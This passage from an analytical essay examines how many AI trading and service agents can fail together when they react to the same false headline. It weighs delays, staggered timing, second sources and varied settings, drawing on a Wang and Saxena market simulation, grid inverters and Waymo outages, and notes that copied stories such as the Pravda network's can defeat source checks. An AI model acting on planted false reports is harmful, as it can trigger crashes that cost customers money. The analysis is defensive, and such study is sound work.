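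The price of a delay is a slower response to true news. Suppose a share f of alarming reports is false, and a share c of the false ones is corrected during the wait. Acting on a false report costs F, and acting late on a true one costs W. Ignoring false reports that outlast the wait, a delay pays if

f × c × F > (1 − f) × W

If one report in 20 is false and half of those are corrected in time, F has to be at least 38 times W for waiting to be worthwhile. F is unlikely to be that large for a customer whose agent is the only one to react, because the agent can sell the shares near the full price and buy them back later. When hundreds of agents react, F is much larger, since each sells at a price that the others have pushed down. Customers may therefore do better if all agents wait, although each customer would prefer his own agent to sell first while the others wait. A broker or a regulator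 would probably have to impose the delay.

Waiting can also cause harm itself, so a delay is safe only where nothing depends on the agent in the meantime. The Waymo cars blocked the streets because they waited, and inverters that pause in momentary cessation deprive the grid of power. An AI agent that controls a delivery route or a hospital's bed list might do similar damage by stopping to think.

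The evidence for staggered timing is better. Giving Wang and Saxena's trading agents different decision cycles prevented most crashes with 400 agents but few with 600, so sales have to be spread over a longer period as the number of agents grows. Informed traders in that market buy 80 shares a second for each dollar of discount. At a discount of no more than $1, they would need at least 1,500 seconds, or 25 minutes, to buy the 120,000 shares of 400 agents. With 800 agents, they would need at least 50 minutes. This simple calculation leaves out the market's own volatility, so the real figures would probably be higher.

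Within a 25-minute window, an agent acts 12.5 minutes late on average. This delay hardly matters for a product recall. But when a true report says that a company is bankrupt, customers whose agents act last lose money to those whose agents act first. Choosing a new random order each time would at least spread that risk among the customers.

Staggering also doesn't help when even a slow stream of actions is too much to handle. The taxis reached the dark junctions at different times over many hours, and the staff still couldn't keep up with their requests. More employees or fewer unnecessary requests would have helped.

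### Second sources and varied settings

An inverter can filter out a brief distortion by measuring the voltage for longer. Rereading a web page doesn't help an AI agent in the same way, because any error on the page will still be there. Asking another copy of the same model helps little, because both copies may misjudge the text for the same reason. The agent needs a source with independent information about the event the page describes.

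Requiring an independent second source stopped the fake headline in Wang and Saxena's simulation, but a story that many sites copy, as in the Pravda network, can look like it has several sources. The requirement also slows the response to true news. An agent that follows it will ignore every genuine exclusive, the most valuable kind of news, until a competitor reports the story too. And a second source can't verify an instruction, which is neither true nor false. An agent can ask the user to confirm the instruction instead, but if many agents do that at once, a company's staff may face the same kind of backlog that Waymo's did.

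Waymo's update works somewhat like a second measurement. A car at a dark signal can now combine what its sensors detect at the junction with the information that the whole district has lost power. Waymo hasn't published figures showing how much this reduces requests. The update also creates a new shared input. If someone marks the wrong district, every car there receives the same mistaken information, though a car that detects a working green light should be able to identify the conflict.

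Varying the settings is the hardest grid remedy to apply to AI agents. Germany gave many older solar systems different cut-off frequencies, which engineers can set exactly. A company can give its agents different models or instructions, but it can't know without testing whether they will respond differently to a particular text. In Wang and Saxena's market, mixing models helped only when one of the models ignored the shock, and varying the investor profiles stopped the headline from causing crashes only when there were few agents.

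Germany's remedy also benefited from the physics of the grid. When frequency is too high, each solar system that disconnects removes some of the surplus power, which lowers the frequency and makes the next disconnection less likely. Stop-losses and Spain's high-voltage trips have the opposite effect, because each one pushes the price or the voltage closer to the next unit's limit. Wang and Saxena tested stop-losses only with one common threshold. Varying the thresholds would probably slow a price collapse and might stop a small one, but after a large shock the sales could still trigger one another. Varied limits are therefore most promising for actions that reduce the condition that triggered them, such as stopping battery charging when the price rises.

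Safeguards outside the model can have exact settings, like an inverter's. A broker could require one confirmation for some accounts and two for others, or trigger the freeze at different price drops. No one has tested such a mixture on AI agents. Two customers with the same shares and instructions would get different results, and the broker would have to explain why. Variation is also undesirable when an input is true and urgent, such as a real recall of a contaminated medicine. If an operator had deliberately made some assistants harder to convince, it would have put the users of those assistants at risk.
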